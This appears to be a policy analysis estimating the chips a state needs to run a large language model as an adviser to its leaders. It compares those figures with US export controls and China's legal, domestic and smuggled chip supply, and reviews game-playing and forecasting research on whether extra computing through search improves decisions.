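The model that a rival most wants to steal may be much larger than V4-Pro. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models. A model ten times as large as V4-Pro in every respect would have 16 trillion parameters, 490 billion of them active, and a file of about 9.6 terabytes. Nine servers with 141 GB chips could hold the weights but would leave little room for conversations, so a tenth is needed and the minimum rises from 8 chips to 80. With B300s, which have twice as much memory, the minimum would be 40.

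Reading and writing would each take about ten times as much work per token. Workload A would need the equivalent of three or four H20 servers on average, fewer than the ten that hold the weights. Keeping up with the busiest hour would take about 43 servers, or about 350 chips. Ten servers would take more than four hours to clear that hour's requests, as would one server running V4-Pro.

Ten times may be too low. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that about 1.9 billion agents using V4-Pro could run at once on all the AI chips that manufacturers could build with memory shipments from 2025 to 2027. For today's most capable models, a summary of the full study in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents. By these estimates, an agent using a top model needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one using V4-Pro.

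The high end would put workload A at about 250 H20 servers, or 2,000 chips, in its busiest hour. But the estimate for top models is based partly on what an agent's work costs per hour, so developers' profit margins may inflate it. A much earlier forecast, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), gave a similar figure. Dean expected the leading models of early 2027 to cost as much to run as a model with 2.5 trillion active parameters, about 51 times as many as V4-Pro has. Dean also expected developers to fit the same abilities into much smaller models by the end of 2027, and the cost of a given level of ability has been falling quickly.

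Model size is the largest uncertainty in the estimate of chips needed for the leaders' own questions. The estimate ranges from a few dozen chips to perhaps two thousand depending on model size, whereas doubling the number of leaders only doubles it.

### Compared with training and with serving the public

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. For a model with *N* active parameters, processing a token takes 2*N* operations in either case. During training, the software also works out how every active weight should change, which takes about 4*N* more. Training on *D* tokens of text therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

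DeepSeek's report gives *D* as 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro. The initial training would therefore have taken about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as much as reading 99 trillion tokens. Workload A, at 220 million tokens a day, would take about 1,200 years to use that much computing, and the newly processed part of workload B would take about a century. Workload C would take 99 days, so its demand is again closer to that of training a model than to that of using one for advice.

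Finishing the training in three months would take about 12,000 chips at the H20's reading speed. This count leaves out a lot of computing, because the formula covers only the initial training, not the later rounds, failed attempts or earlier experiments. Ord estimates that the later rounds for one Grok model took about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the total calculated here for V4-Pro.

Serving the public takes far more computing power still. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power by peak arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, depending on input length. Google reported handling 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services in 2026, probably counting both input and output, which is nearly half a million times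 workload A's average rate. All providers together handle an estimated 5 billion a second, or two million times workload A's rate. Li and Bye calculated a figure of 1.9 billion agents for the same model, also about two million times workload B's 1,000.

A single company can already use more tokens than any of the three workloads. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 2 trillion a day, twice as many as workload C (though much of Meta's total was probably cached text). Apple reportedly allows some software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. Epoch AI calculates that this would pay for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 and the input that goes with them, more than the 20 million that all twenty leaders in workload A use together.

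### Two ways to get the number wrong

Analysts often add up chips by their peak arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), for instance, counts the major developers' chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations by those of an Nvidia H100. Peak arithmetic is a sensible measure for training, and US export rules also classify chips mainly by it, but it can badly misstate how useful a chip is for inference. A server of eight B300s has the peak arithmetic of about 365 H20s, but it writes one user's answer only 1.42 times as fast as eight H20s do.

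Epoch AI has since begun to correct for this with an index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026), that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Dean's forecast likewise uses bandwidth, not peak arithmetic, to work out how many copies of a model a company could run. The choice of measure matters even for the world's total. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times.

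Arithmetic speed also matters, because reading depends on it. Workload C is all reading, so the H20's weak arithmetic affects the whole workload. Reading also takes up about three quarters of the server time in workload A, because the leaders attach long files. Using an H20 is a small disadvantage while the model is writing but a much larger one while it is reading. If the leaders asked short questions instead, the system would need fewer chips for its busiest hour.

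The other common error is to apply a speed measured with many users to a single user, or the reverse. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results from the industry body MLCommons for the same type of Nvidia machine, the Vera Rubin NVL72. The machine produced 48,929 tokens a second when handling 1,536 requests at once, and 804 when handling five. A 20,000-token answer would have taken more than ten minutes in the first test, where each user got about 32 tokens a second, and about two minutes in the second. Someone who applied the 48,929 figure to a single user might expect that answer in under half a second.

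The reverse error is to overestimate how many chips a small system needs. An analyst who knew only that one H20 server generates 271 tokens a second for one user might assign a server to each of workload B's 1,000 agents, for a total of 8,000 chips. The agents need only about 40 chips if their records are short and their requests are batched.

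## Comparing that number with the chips a rival can get

Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro for twenty leaders takes between 8 and 64 chips, and running it for 1,000 staff agents takes between 40 and 280. Reading a trillion tokens of intelligence a day takes 11,000 or more. China is the obvious rival to compare with these numbers, because it is the main target of US chip controls and analysts have studied its supply closely. (A smaller sanctioned state without a chip industry would have much less to draw on.)

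### What the controls measure

US rules rate a chip mainly by its *total processing performance* (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations, but the bit length is double, so the rating stays the same. If a chip has different ratings at different bit lengths, the rules use the highest one.

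TPP leaves out memory, which sets the minimum number of chips a small advisory system needs. The approximate figures for four Nvidia chips show how poorly a chip's TPP can predict its memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 96 or 141 GB | 4.0 or 4.8 terabytes a second |
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.4 terabytes a second |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 terabytes a second |
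| B300 | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 terabytes a second |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but more and faster memory, because of how the export rules developed. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence for chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower connections. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by basing the limits on TPP and on TPP per square millimetre of chip. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of their connections, and so did some slower ones. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits and had no reason to cut its memory.

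In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and additional chipmaking equipment. These controls limit what China can manufacture, in addition to the TPP limits on what it can buy. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

Advice to leaders is among the uses the controls are meant to prevent. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists military decision-making aided by AI models, which it says improve speed, accuracy, planning and logistics. It also says that developing these abilities requires the processing power of advanced chips. This argument is sound for training a model but weak for running a finished one for a few dozen people.

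In January 2026 the government loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence to sell these chips to China, but now they judge each application on its merits. B300s exceed both limits, so the presumption of refusal still applies to them.

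Under the January rule, shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must also certify that the sale doesn't break the separate rules on military users. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the research group IAPS, casts doubt on whether anyone could enforce this last condition. It points out that an American exporter can't see who uses a chip once it is in China, and that the Chinese military has issued dozens of tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. One server of eight H200s can run V4-Pro, so a single machine in a licensed order of thousands could run the advisory system.

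### The threshold for rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export.

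The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. (It also formally repealed a control on model weights that the government had never enforced.)

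"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the limit is about 758 chips, or about 95 servers. For the much faster B300, it is about 220 chips, or 28 servers.

All but the largest of the workloads fall well below the threshold. The table converts the H20 counts from the previous section into TPP.

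| Workload | H20s | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaders' questions, busiest hour | 64 | 0.15 million | 1.3% |
| B: staff agents with million-token records | 280 | 0.66 million | 5.5% |
| A, with a model at the high end of the size estimates | 2,000 | 4.7 million | 39% |
| C: bulk reading, with a very small model as filter | 330 | 0.78 million | 6.5% |
| C, unfiltered | 11,000 | 26 million | 217% |

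A system that used faster chips would have a higher total TPP, because much of their arithmetic capacity would go unused while the model was writing. Even so, eight servers of H200s come to only about 1 million TPP, or 8% of the threshold.

The threshold applies only to chips in data centres that sell access. Shipping an H100 or H200 to China requires a licence even for a single chip, so this comparison does not mean that the rules let China have 95 servers. The threshold may also be stricter than it looks. Morrison Foerster describes it as a limit on what a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides to companies from the restricted countries. On that reading, the limit could apply to a small customer if the same data centre already served a large Chinese company.

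The analyst also has to check the rules on military and military-intelligence users, which apply to some exports regardless of the chip's performance. A general staff using the system would probably count as a military user, but the civilian office of a head of government might not.

A state with a choice would run its adviser on machines in its own building, because renting chips would put the weights and its leaders' secret questions on machines that a foreign company owns and another government can inspect. Nvidia has also tightened its own checks in response to the rule. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that the company will require firms that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations.

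### How many chips China has

Estimates of China's chip supply usually use H100-equivalents, a unit based on peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a total of just under 2 million by the end of 2025. This includes chips bought legally, made in China or smuggled in, but excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The largest legal purchases were of H20s. China imported almost $18 billion worth of them between their introduction in 2024 and the new licence requirement in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Since each H20 has 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, that is about 1.5 million H20s.

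Sales of the H200 and related chips have been below the January rule's cap, which IAPS estimated would permit about 890,000 chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Deccan Chronicle. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, that would be between 70,000 and 100,000 chips, which China keeps whether or not sales resume.

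Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI chips, which it sells as Ascend. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce only about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will equal between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. He also says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. These figures suggest that Huawei will make between 310,000 and 1.3 million chips in 2026.

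Smuggling is the hardest source to estimate. Epoch AI started from indictments and news investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. In actual chips, the median is 466,000 and the range is 211,000 to 1.1 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that gets detected, which Epoch AI could place only between 10% and 80%.

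The most recent estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. If each chip draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips.

Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from customs records. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it goes next. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues found that servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server. They count at least $11 billion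 of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy about 220,000 chips. Juniewicz's earlier *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a smaller gap of the same kind for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

No good estimate exists of how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad, but the reaction to the November rule gives some idea. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's findings. At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip per hour, that would rent roughly 500,000 to 700,000 chips for a year. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a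 licence, so this supply may shrink further.

### Huawei servers and desktop computers

A chip is useful to the adviser only if it can run the model. The Chinese city of Dongguan already runs the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's Ascend hardware. In 2025, Huawei's engineers published speeds for the same model on a machine that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip processed 6,688 input tokens a second, and generated 1,943 output tokens a second when each user received at least 20 a second.

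Those speeds are well above the ones LMSYS measured on the H20, where each chip read about 1,060 tokens a second and wrote about 580. The comparison favours Huawei because it ran R1, which has 37 billion active parameters to V4-Pro's 49 billion, used much shorter inputs, and tested its own product. But the 910C also has about five times the H20's arithmetic speed, so a large lead in reading is plausible. Feith notes that even Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, lags the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. A chip doesn't need to match the H100 for this purpose, though, since the much weaker H20 can already do the work.

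Memory is tighter. A 910C has 128 GB, so a server of eight has 1,024 GB, which is enough for R1 at one byte per parameter. V4-Pro's 960 GB file would leave almost no room for conversations, and the chip has no built-in support for the half-byte format in which DeepSeek stores most of the weights. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro would take up 1,600 GB and need two servers.

Some computers that can run a large model fall outside the controls. Apple sold its 2025 Mac Studio, a desktop computer, with up to 512 GB of ordinary memory, enough for R1 at half a byte per parameter. The memory moves about 0.8 terabytes a second, so the computer can fetch R1's active weights at most 44 times a second. In early tests, it generated about 20 tokens a second, somewhat faster than most people read.

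The Mac Studio is slow at reading because it does only about 28 trillion operations a second, roughly a hundredth of what an H20 server can do. If it reached 35% of its peak speed, as the H20s did, it would read about 130 tokens a second with R1 and take 13 minutes to read a 100,000-token file. Handling workload A's daily volume of text, in shorter requests spread evenly over 24 hours, would take about thirty of these computers, at a total cost of around $300,000. They would still fall far behind in the busiest hour.

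Smaller models have also improved a great deal since R1 came out nearly two years ago. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as R1, so it should run about three times as fast on the same machine. Desktop computers could therefore give a few officials a slow but usable adviser even if a country had no AI chips. They couldn't run one of today's largest models at a useful speed.

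### Dividing supply by need

The simplest comparison is with the H20s China bought legally, because the previous section measured the workloads on that chip. The table also shows what share of each other source the workloads would use if that source were China's only supply of chips. It uses the low end of the estimates for smuggled chips and Huawei's output.

| Workload | H20s bought legally (1.5 million chips) | Smuggled chips by the end of 2025 (211,000) | Huawei's output in 2026 (310,000) |
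|---|---|---|---|
| A, busiest hour | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| A, with a model at the high end of the size estimates | 0.13% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| B, with million-token records | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| C, unfiltered | 0.7 to 1.7% | 0.6 to 1.3% | 1.2 to 2.8% |

For workloads A and B, the table counts each smuggled or Huawei chip as equal to an H20. This probably overstates the share of those chips the workloads would need, since most of them are faster than an H20. Workload C is all reading, so its last two columns compare arithmetic speed instead. This comparison counts a B300 as 2.3 H100s and assumes the other chips get as close to their peak speed as the H20s did.

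China could run all three workloads from any one of these sources. It could still run the leaders' questions if the estimates of supply were a hundred times too high. Workload C has less room for error, but it would still fit in one large data centre. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. IAPS put Colossus 2 at the equivalent of about 280,000 H200s in March 2026. If Colossus 2 has not shrunk since, Horinger has the arithmetic capacity of at least about 20,000 H100s, and workload C would use between 8% and 20% of that.

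These percentages can mislead because Chinese companies own most of the chips and already use them to train models and serve customers. If the state took chips for its adviser, other users would have to do without them. The Chinese government does have ways to direct computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a national network, launched in 2022, that is supposed to pool computing power across the country like electricity on a grid. But a shared network is poorly suited to a system that handles secrets, and chips spread over many cities can't work together as one fast machine.

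The disruption caused by taking chips from a company therefore depends on the workload. A cloud company with tens of thousands of servers would barely be affected by losing eight. Taking 11,000 H20s for workload C could delay a company's next model or slow its service to the public, and ministers would have to decide whether reading every intercepted message was worth that. A government might also not trust American chips with its most secret discussions, or might not want to depend on smuggled machines that it can't send back for repair. Either concern would be a reason to use Huawei's chips, and Huawei makes more than enough for every workload except perhaps C.

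The other common mistake is to ignore memory when counting chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its estimates in H100-equivalents but cautions that arithmetic speed alone is not enough. The 1.5 million H20s match 220,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, and that many H100s would have about 18 million GB of memory. The H20s actually have at least 140 million GB, about eight times as much. An analyst who relied on H100-equivalents would badly underestimate how many copies of a large model China can run for small groups of users.

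An analyst could also make the opposite error and overestimate the supply by a factor of ten or more by counting processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei's chips if it used all its most advanced production lines for them. That is far more than any estimate of the AI chips Huawei actually sells. A processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) attached before it can run a large model quickly, and HBM is probably the scarcer part in China. The control on HBM may therefore limit China's AI services more than the control on finished chips does, although Huawei could still fill eight servers under any plausible HBM shortage.

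### Why enforcement works better against thousands of chips

A data centre with 10,000 chips draws 15 to 20 megawatts, as much as a small town, and needs a large building and a high-capacity grid connection. Eight H20 servers draw less than 100 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary server room. Large orders also attract attention from sellers. In one of Epoch AI's cases, a broker's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was big enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still lists the order among the diversions not known to have failed.

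Large-scale smuggling is also riskier because it requires repeated purchases. Suppose each illegally acquired server has a 1% chance of exposing the operation. A buyer who needs eight servers has about an 8% chance of being caught, while one who needs a thousand is almost certain to be. Real shipments contain many servers, so the chances are not independent, but the risk still grows with volume. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover the earlier deals as well, but by then the chips are usually in China and the investigation does not recover them.

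The known cases range from a handful of chips to tens of thousands. The largest involves employees of the server maker Supermicro and about 80,000 chips, while a merchant in Shenzhen allegedly handled 60 and a college student six. The merchant's chips were older A100s, but 60 is close to the number workload A needs in its busiest hour. In 2024, journalists found more than 70 distributors in China selling restricted chips, and many said they had dozens each month. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit trade, concluded from Chinese government records that restricted Nvidia chips have probably reached universities and research institutions. These buyers need far fewer chips than an AI company does.

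Stricter enforcement would raise prices and cut volumes, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to serve the public. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could serve 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. The United States would have had to stop about 79% of the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate to keep China's smuggled supply below 100,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, and 99.99% to keep it below the 64 chips in workload A's eight servers. Higher prices would not do much to deny a state those servers either. Smuggled servers can cost up to twice the normal price, but at $900,000 each, eight would still cost only about $7 million.

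## Checking whether large-scale search changes the answer

The chip counts so far assume that the model answers each question once. Large-scale search, in which the model compares many candidate plans, can take thousands of times as much computing power per question. If good advice depended on this kind of search, a few servers would not be enough.

Suppose two rival governments have the same model weights, but one has eight servers and the other has 80,000. In a dispute over a strait, the first government can ask for a handful of plans and test each against a few likely responses. The second can draft thousands, test each against every response its staff can imagine, and discard those that fail. It may find an option that the first government never considered. It can also run the model from its rival's position to predict what advice the rival is getting. Because the two are competing, the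 first government may lose the disputes that matter even if its adviser is good in absolute terms.

On this argument, chip controls matter more as models improve. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, said in the interview with Heim that longer reasoning strengthens the case for controls, because countries will need far more computing power for purposes such as national defence. Heim agreed, and added that in AI research, someone with ten times a competitor's computing power has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees.

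More chips can produce more plans, but the argument also depends on the extra plans leading to better decisions. The evidence for that varies greatly with the kind of problem.

### How the methods work

In *longer reasoning*, the model writes more before it answers. It might consider a blockade, notice that a neutral country's ships would have to pass through it, and consider inspections instead. Extra chips can't speed this up much, because each token depends on the ones before it.

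*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question many times. The software picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ, and the system then has to choose one. It can take the most common answer, use a model to score them all, or apply a test, such as running code to see whether it works. The chips have to process any attached documents only once and can generate many answers at the same time.

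OpenAI's o3 model appears to have worked this way on a set of 100 abstract puzzles. According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, it used 33 million tokens in its cheaper mode and 5.7 billion in its expensive one, with about 55,000 tokens in each chain of reasoning. That is six attempts per puzzle in the cheaper mode and about a thousand in the expensive one. In the expensive mode, each puzzle took 57 million tokens, almost three times the daily output of workload A, the questions from twenty leaders. One H20 server writing many answers at once would need nearly three and a half hours to produce that many tokens.

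*Tree search* looks ahead through moves and replies. If each side has five sensible options at every step, there are 15,625 possible sequences of six steps and 390,625 of eight. Extra computing power therefore adds depth slowly, and 10,000 times as much lets the program look fewer than six steps further ahead. Practical programs examine only some of the sequences. They use a neural network to pick out promising moves and to estimate how good a position is, so they can stop long before the end of the game.

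A *simulated crisis* extends the exercise in which copies of the model play a government and its adversary. Other copies may play generals, allies or financial markets. Each copy receives only what its actor would know, reasons in private and then announces a move. A referee, which can be another copy, works out the consequences and starts the next turn. Staff then compare how often each opening plan ends badly across repeated runs.

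### Evidence from games

Games are the best place to measure search, because researchers can vary the computing power and count the wins. In poker, better methods have greatly reduced the computing power needed. Libratus, which beat four professionals at the two-player game in 2017, took about 15 million core hours to prepare (a core is one processing unit of an ordinary computer chip) and used 1,400 cores while playing. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) describes its successor, Pluribus, which needed 12,400 core hours and 28 cores. Pluribus used about 1/1,200 as much computing to prepare and 1/50 as much in live play, even though it faced five opponents instead of one.

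Pluribus saved computing power mostly by looking ahead less. It searched a few moves ahead and then assumed that each player would continue in one of five ways. An advance of this size could make up for a government's 50-fold shortfall in chips, but only until its rival learned the same method.

Diplomacy is closer to statecraft, because seven players, each in charge of a European power, negotiate in private and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. According to Meta, Cicero first uses the conversations so far to predict every player's moves and what the others expect Cicero to do. A planning step then repeatedly looks for moves that would do better against those predictions,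 while keeping the predictions close to how people play.

That last condition matters for the objection. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can find an unbeatable strategy by playing against itself for long enough. Games that involve cooperation offer no such guarantee, so a program needs evidence of how people behave as well as computing power. Live search in Diplomacy also takes a lot of computing power. *DipLLM* (2025), a later Diplomacy project, describes such search as slow and demanding, and ran most of its comparisons without it for that reason.

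The most useful measurements for the objection come from Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. A player with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two games in three. Jones points out that such a player would also win two-thirds of the time if each player simply drew one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number won.

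This result is easy to misapply because it concerns computing power used for training. The two players had different weights and did the same amount of live search. To compare players with the same weights, an analyst needs another of Jones's findings, that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much live search. Doubling the training therefore has the same effect as doing about 2.3 times as much search. A player with the same weights as its opponent would need 2.3 times as much live search to win two games in three, and with ten times as much it would win about nine in ten.

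If statecraft worked like Hex, a 10,000-fold advantage would be overwhelming and the objection would succeed. But even in Hex the gains from search level off. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew from 1 position to 512, and the best players reached perfect play, which more computing can't improve. Jones warned that the smooth pattern might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago, though these also concern training.

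Search helped much less in Stratego, a war game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat the most successful human player in the game's history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. It also reports how the program's playing strength changed with the amount of live search. The last column below converts the paper's ratings into an expected score against the version with no search, counting a draw as half a win.

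| Live search | Seconds per move on one H100 | Rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 2095 | 50% |
| 10 moves ahead, 200 play-outs | 0.26 | 2169 | 60% |
| 40 moves ahead, 1,000 play-outs | 1.26 | 2218 | 67% |
| The same, with a crude guess about hidden pieces | 1.07 | 2148 | 58% |
| The same, free to depart from the trained network | 1.26 | 1733 | 11% |

In Stratego, about 300 times as much computing power gave the same advantage that 2.3 times as much would give in Hex. Sokota and colleagues caution that ratings understate some differences in Stratego, because good players must randomise. More than half of the gain disappeared when the program had a poor idea of its opponent's hidden pieces. For a government, the equivalent is poor intelligence about the other side, which extra chips can't fix.

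The last row shows a risk of simulating foreign leaders. Ataraxos evaluates a move by playing both sides itself. When its search was not tied to the moves it had learned in training, it found moves that beat its simulated opponent but failed against other players, and it did far worse than it would have without any search.

Training strong programs for Stratego and the online strategy game Generals.io took little hardware. Training Ataraxos to play Stratego cost less than $8,000. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four GPUs and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Both projects relied on exact copies of their games that ran at millions of steps a second. Sokota and colleagues accordingly limit the promise of their method to problems that have "fast, accurate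 simulators". Nobody has such a simulator for a dispute between governments.

### Language models and the verifier problem

A *verifier* is any means of telling which of several candidate answers is right or best, such as the final score in a game. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much language models gain from repeated sampling with and without a good verifier. A DeepSeek model of the time fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts, and automatic tests to pick out the repairs that worked, it fixed 56%. A weaker model with more computing power therefore beat the best single-attempt system, which fixed 43%.

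The pattern was very different for mathematics problems with no automatic test. A small model from Meta found the right answer at least once in 100 attempts for 82.9% of the problems, and in 10,000 attempts for 98.4%. But the system had to choose one answer to submit, either by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. Using a hundred times as much computing power raised its success rate by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%, because the system often failed to select right answers it had already produced.

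Most verifiers fall between these extremes, and accept some wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this puts a ceiling on what repeated sampling can achieve. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right and *f* the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. If the verifier accepts every right answer, then

share of accepted answers that are right = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

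Suppose one plan in five is good, and the verifier passes every good plan but also a tenth of the bad ones. A plan that passes is then good 71% of the time. If only one plan in a hundred is good, as might be true of a hard problem, a plan that passes is good only 9% of the time. Making more attempts raises the chance that some plan will pass, but it doesn't change these percentages.

When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts on their programming problems was often below ten, even if computing was free. It fell to zero for some weak models when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the reward for a right one. The harm from a bad blockade plan can easily exceed the benefit of a good one. Majority voting doesn't solve this problem, because it requires answers that match exactly and no two memos on a blockade are the same.

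The models in both studies are old, and current models solve many of the same problems on the first attempt. The ceiling still applies to them, and it applies equally to two governments that use the same weights and verifier, however many chips each has.

### Evidence from forecasting, war games and judgement

Forecasting is a better test than programming, because much of a leader's decision depends on guesses about what others will do. Researchers usually measure forecasts by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

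*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, on a standard test. The system makes ten separate forecasts for each question and reconciles them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a small trained model to compare a forecast with the answers to related questions. Both papers report the effect of changing one part at a time.

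| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging ten forecasts (Alur and colleagues) | 0.118 | 0.114 | 3.6% |
| Correcting the average with a simple formula (Alur and colleagues) | 0.114 | 0.108 | 5.6% |
| Giving the model access to news (Alur and colleagues) | 0.361 | 0.100 | 72% |
| Averaging ten forecasts (Yuan and colleagues) | 0.152 | 0.142 | 6.6% |
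| Reconciling related forecasts (Yuan and colleagues) | 0.152 | 0.138 | 9.3% |

Ten times as much computing power brought only a modest improvement, and most of it came from the first increases. Alur and colleagues found a large gain from one forecast to five and a small one from five to fifteen. The formula in the second row takes almost no computing. It moves forecasts away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Access to news made by far the largest difference, although that comparison used only 64 questions.

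When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read all ten forecasts and pick the best, it scored 0.119, worse than the plain average. A supervising model that identified where the ten disagreed and searched the news to settle those points did slightly better than the average.

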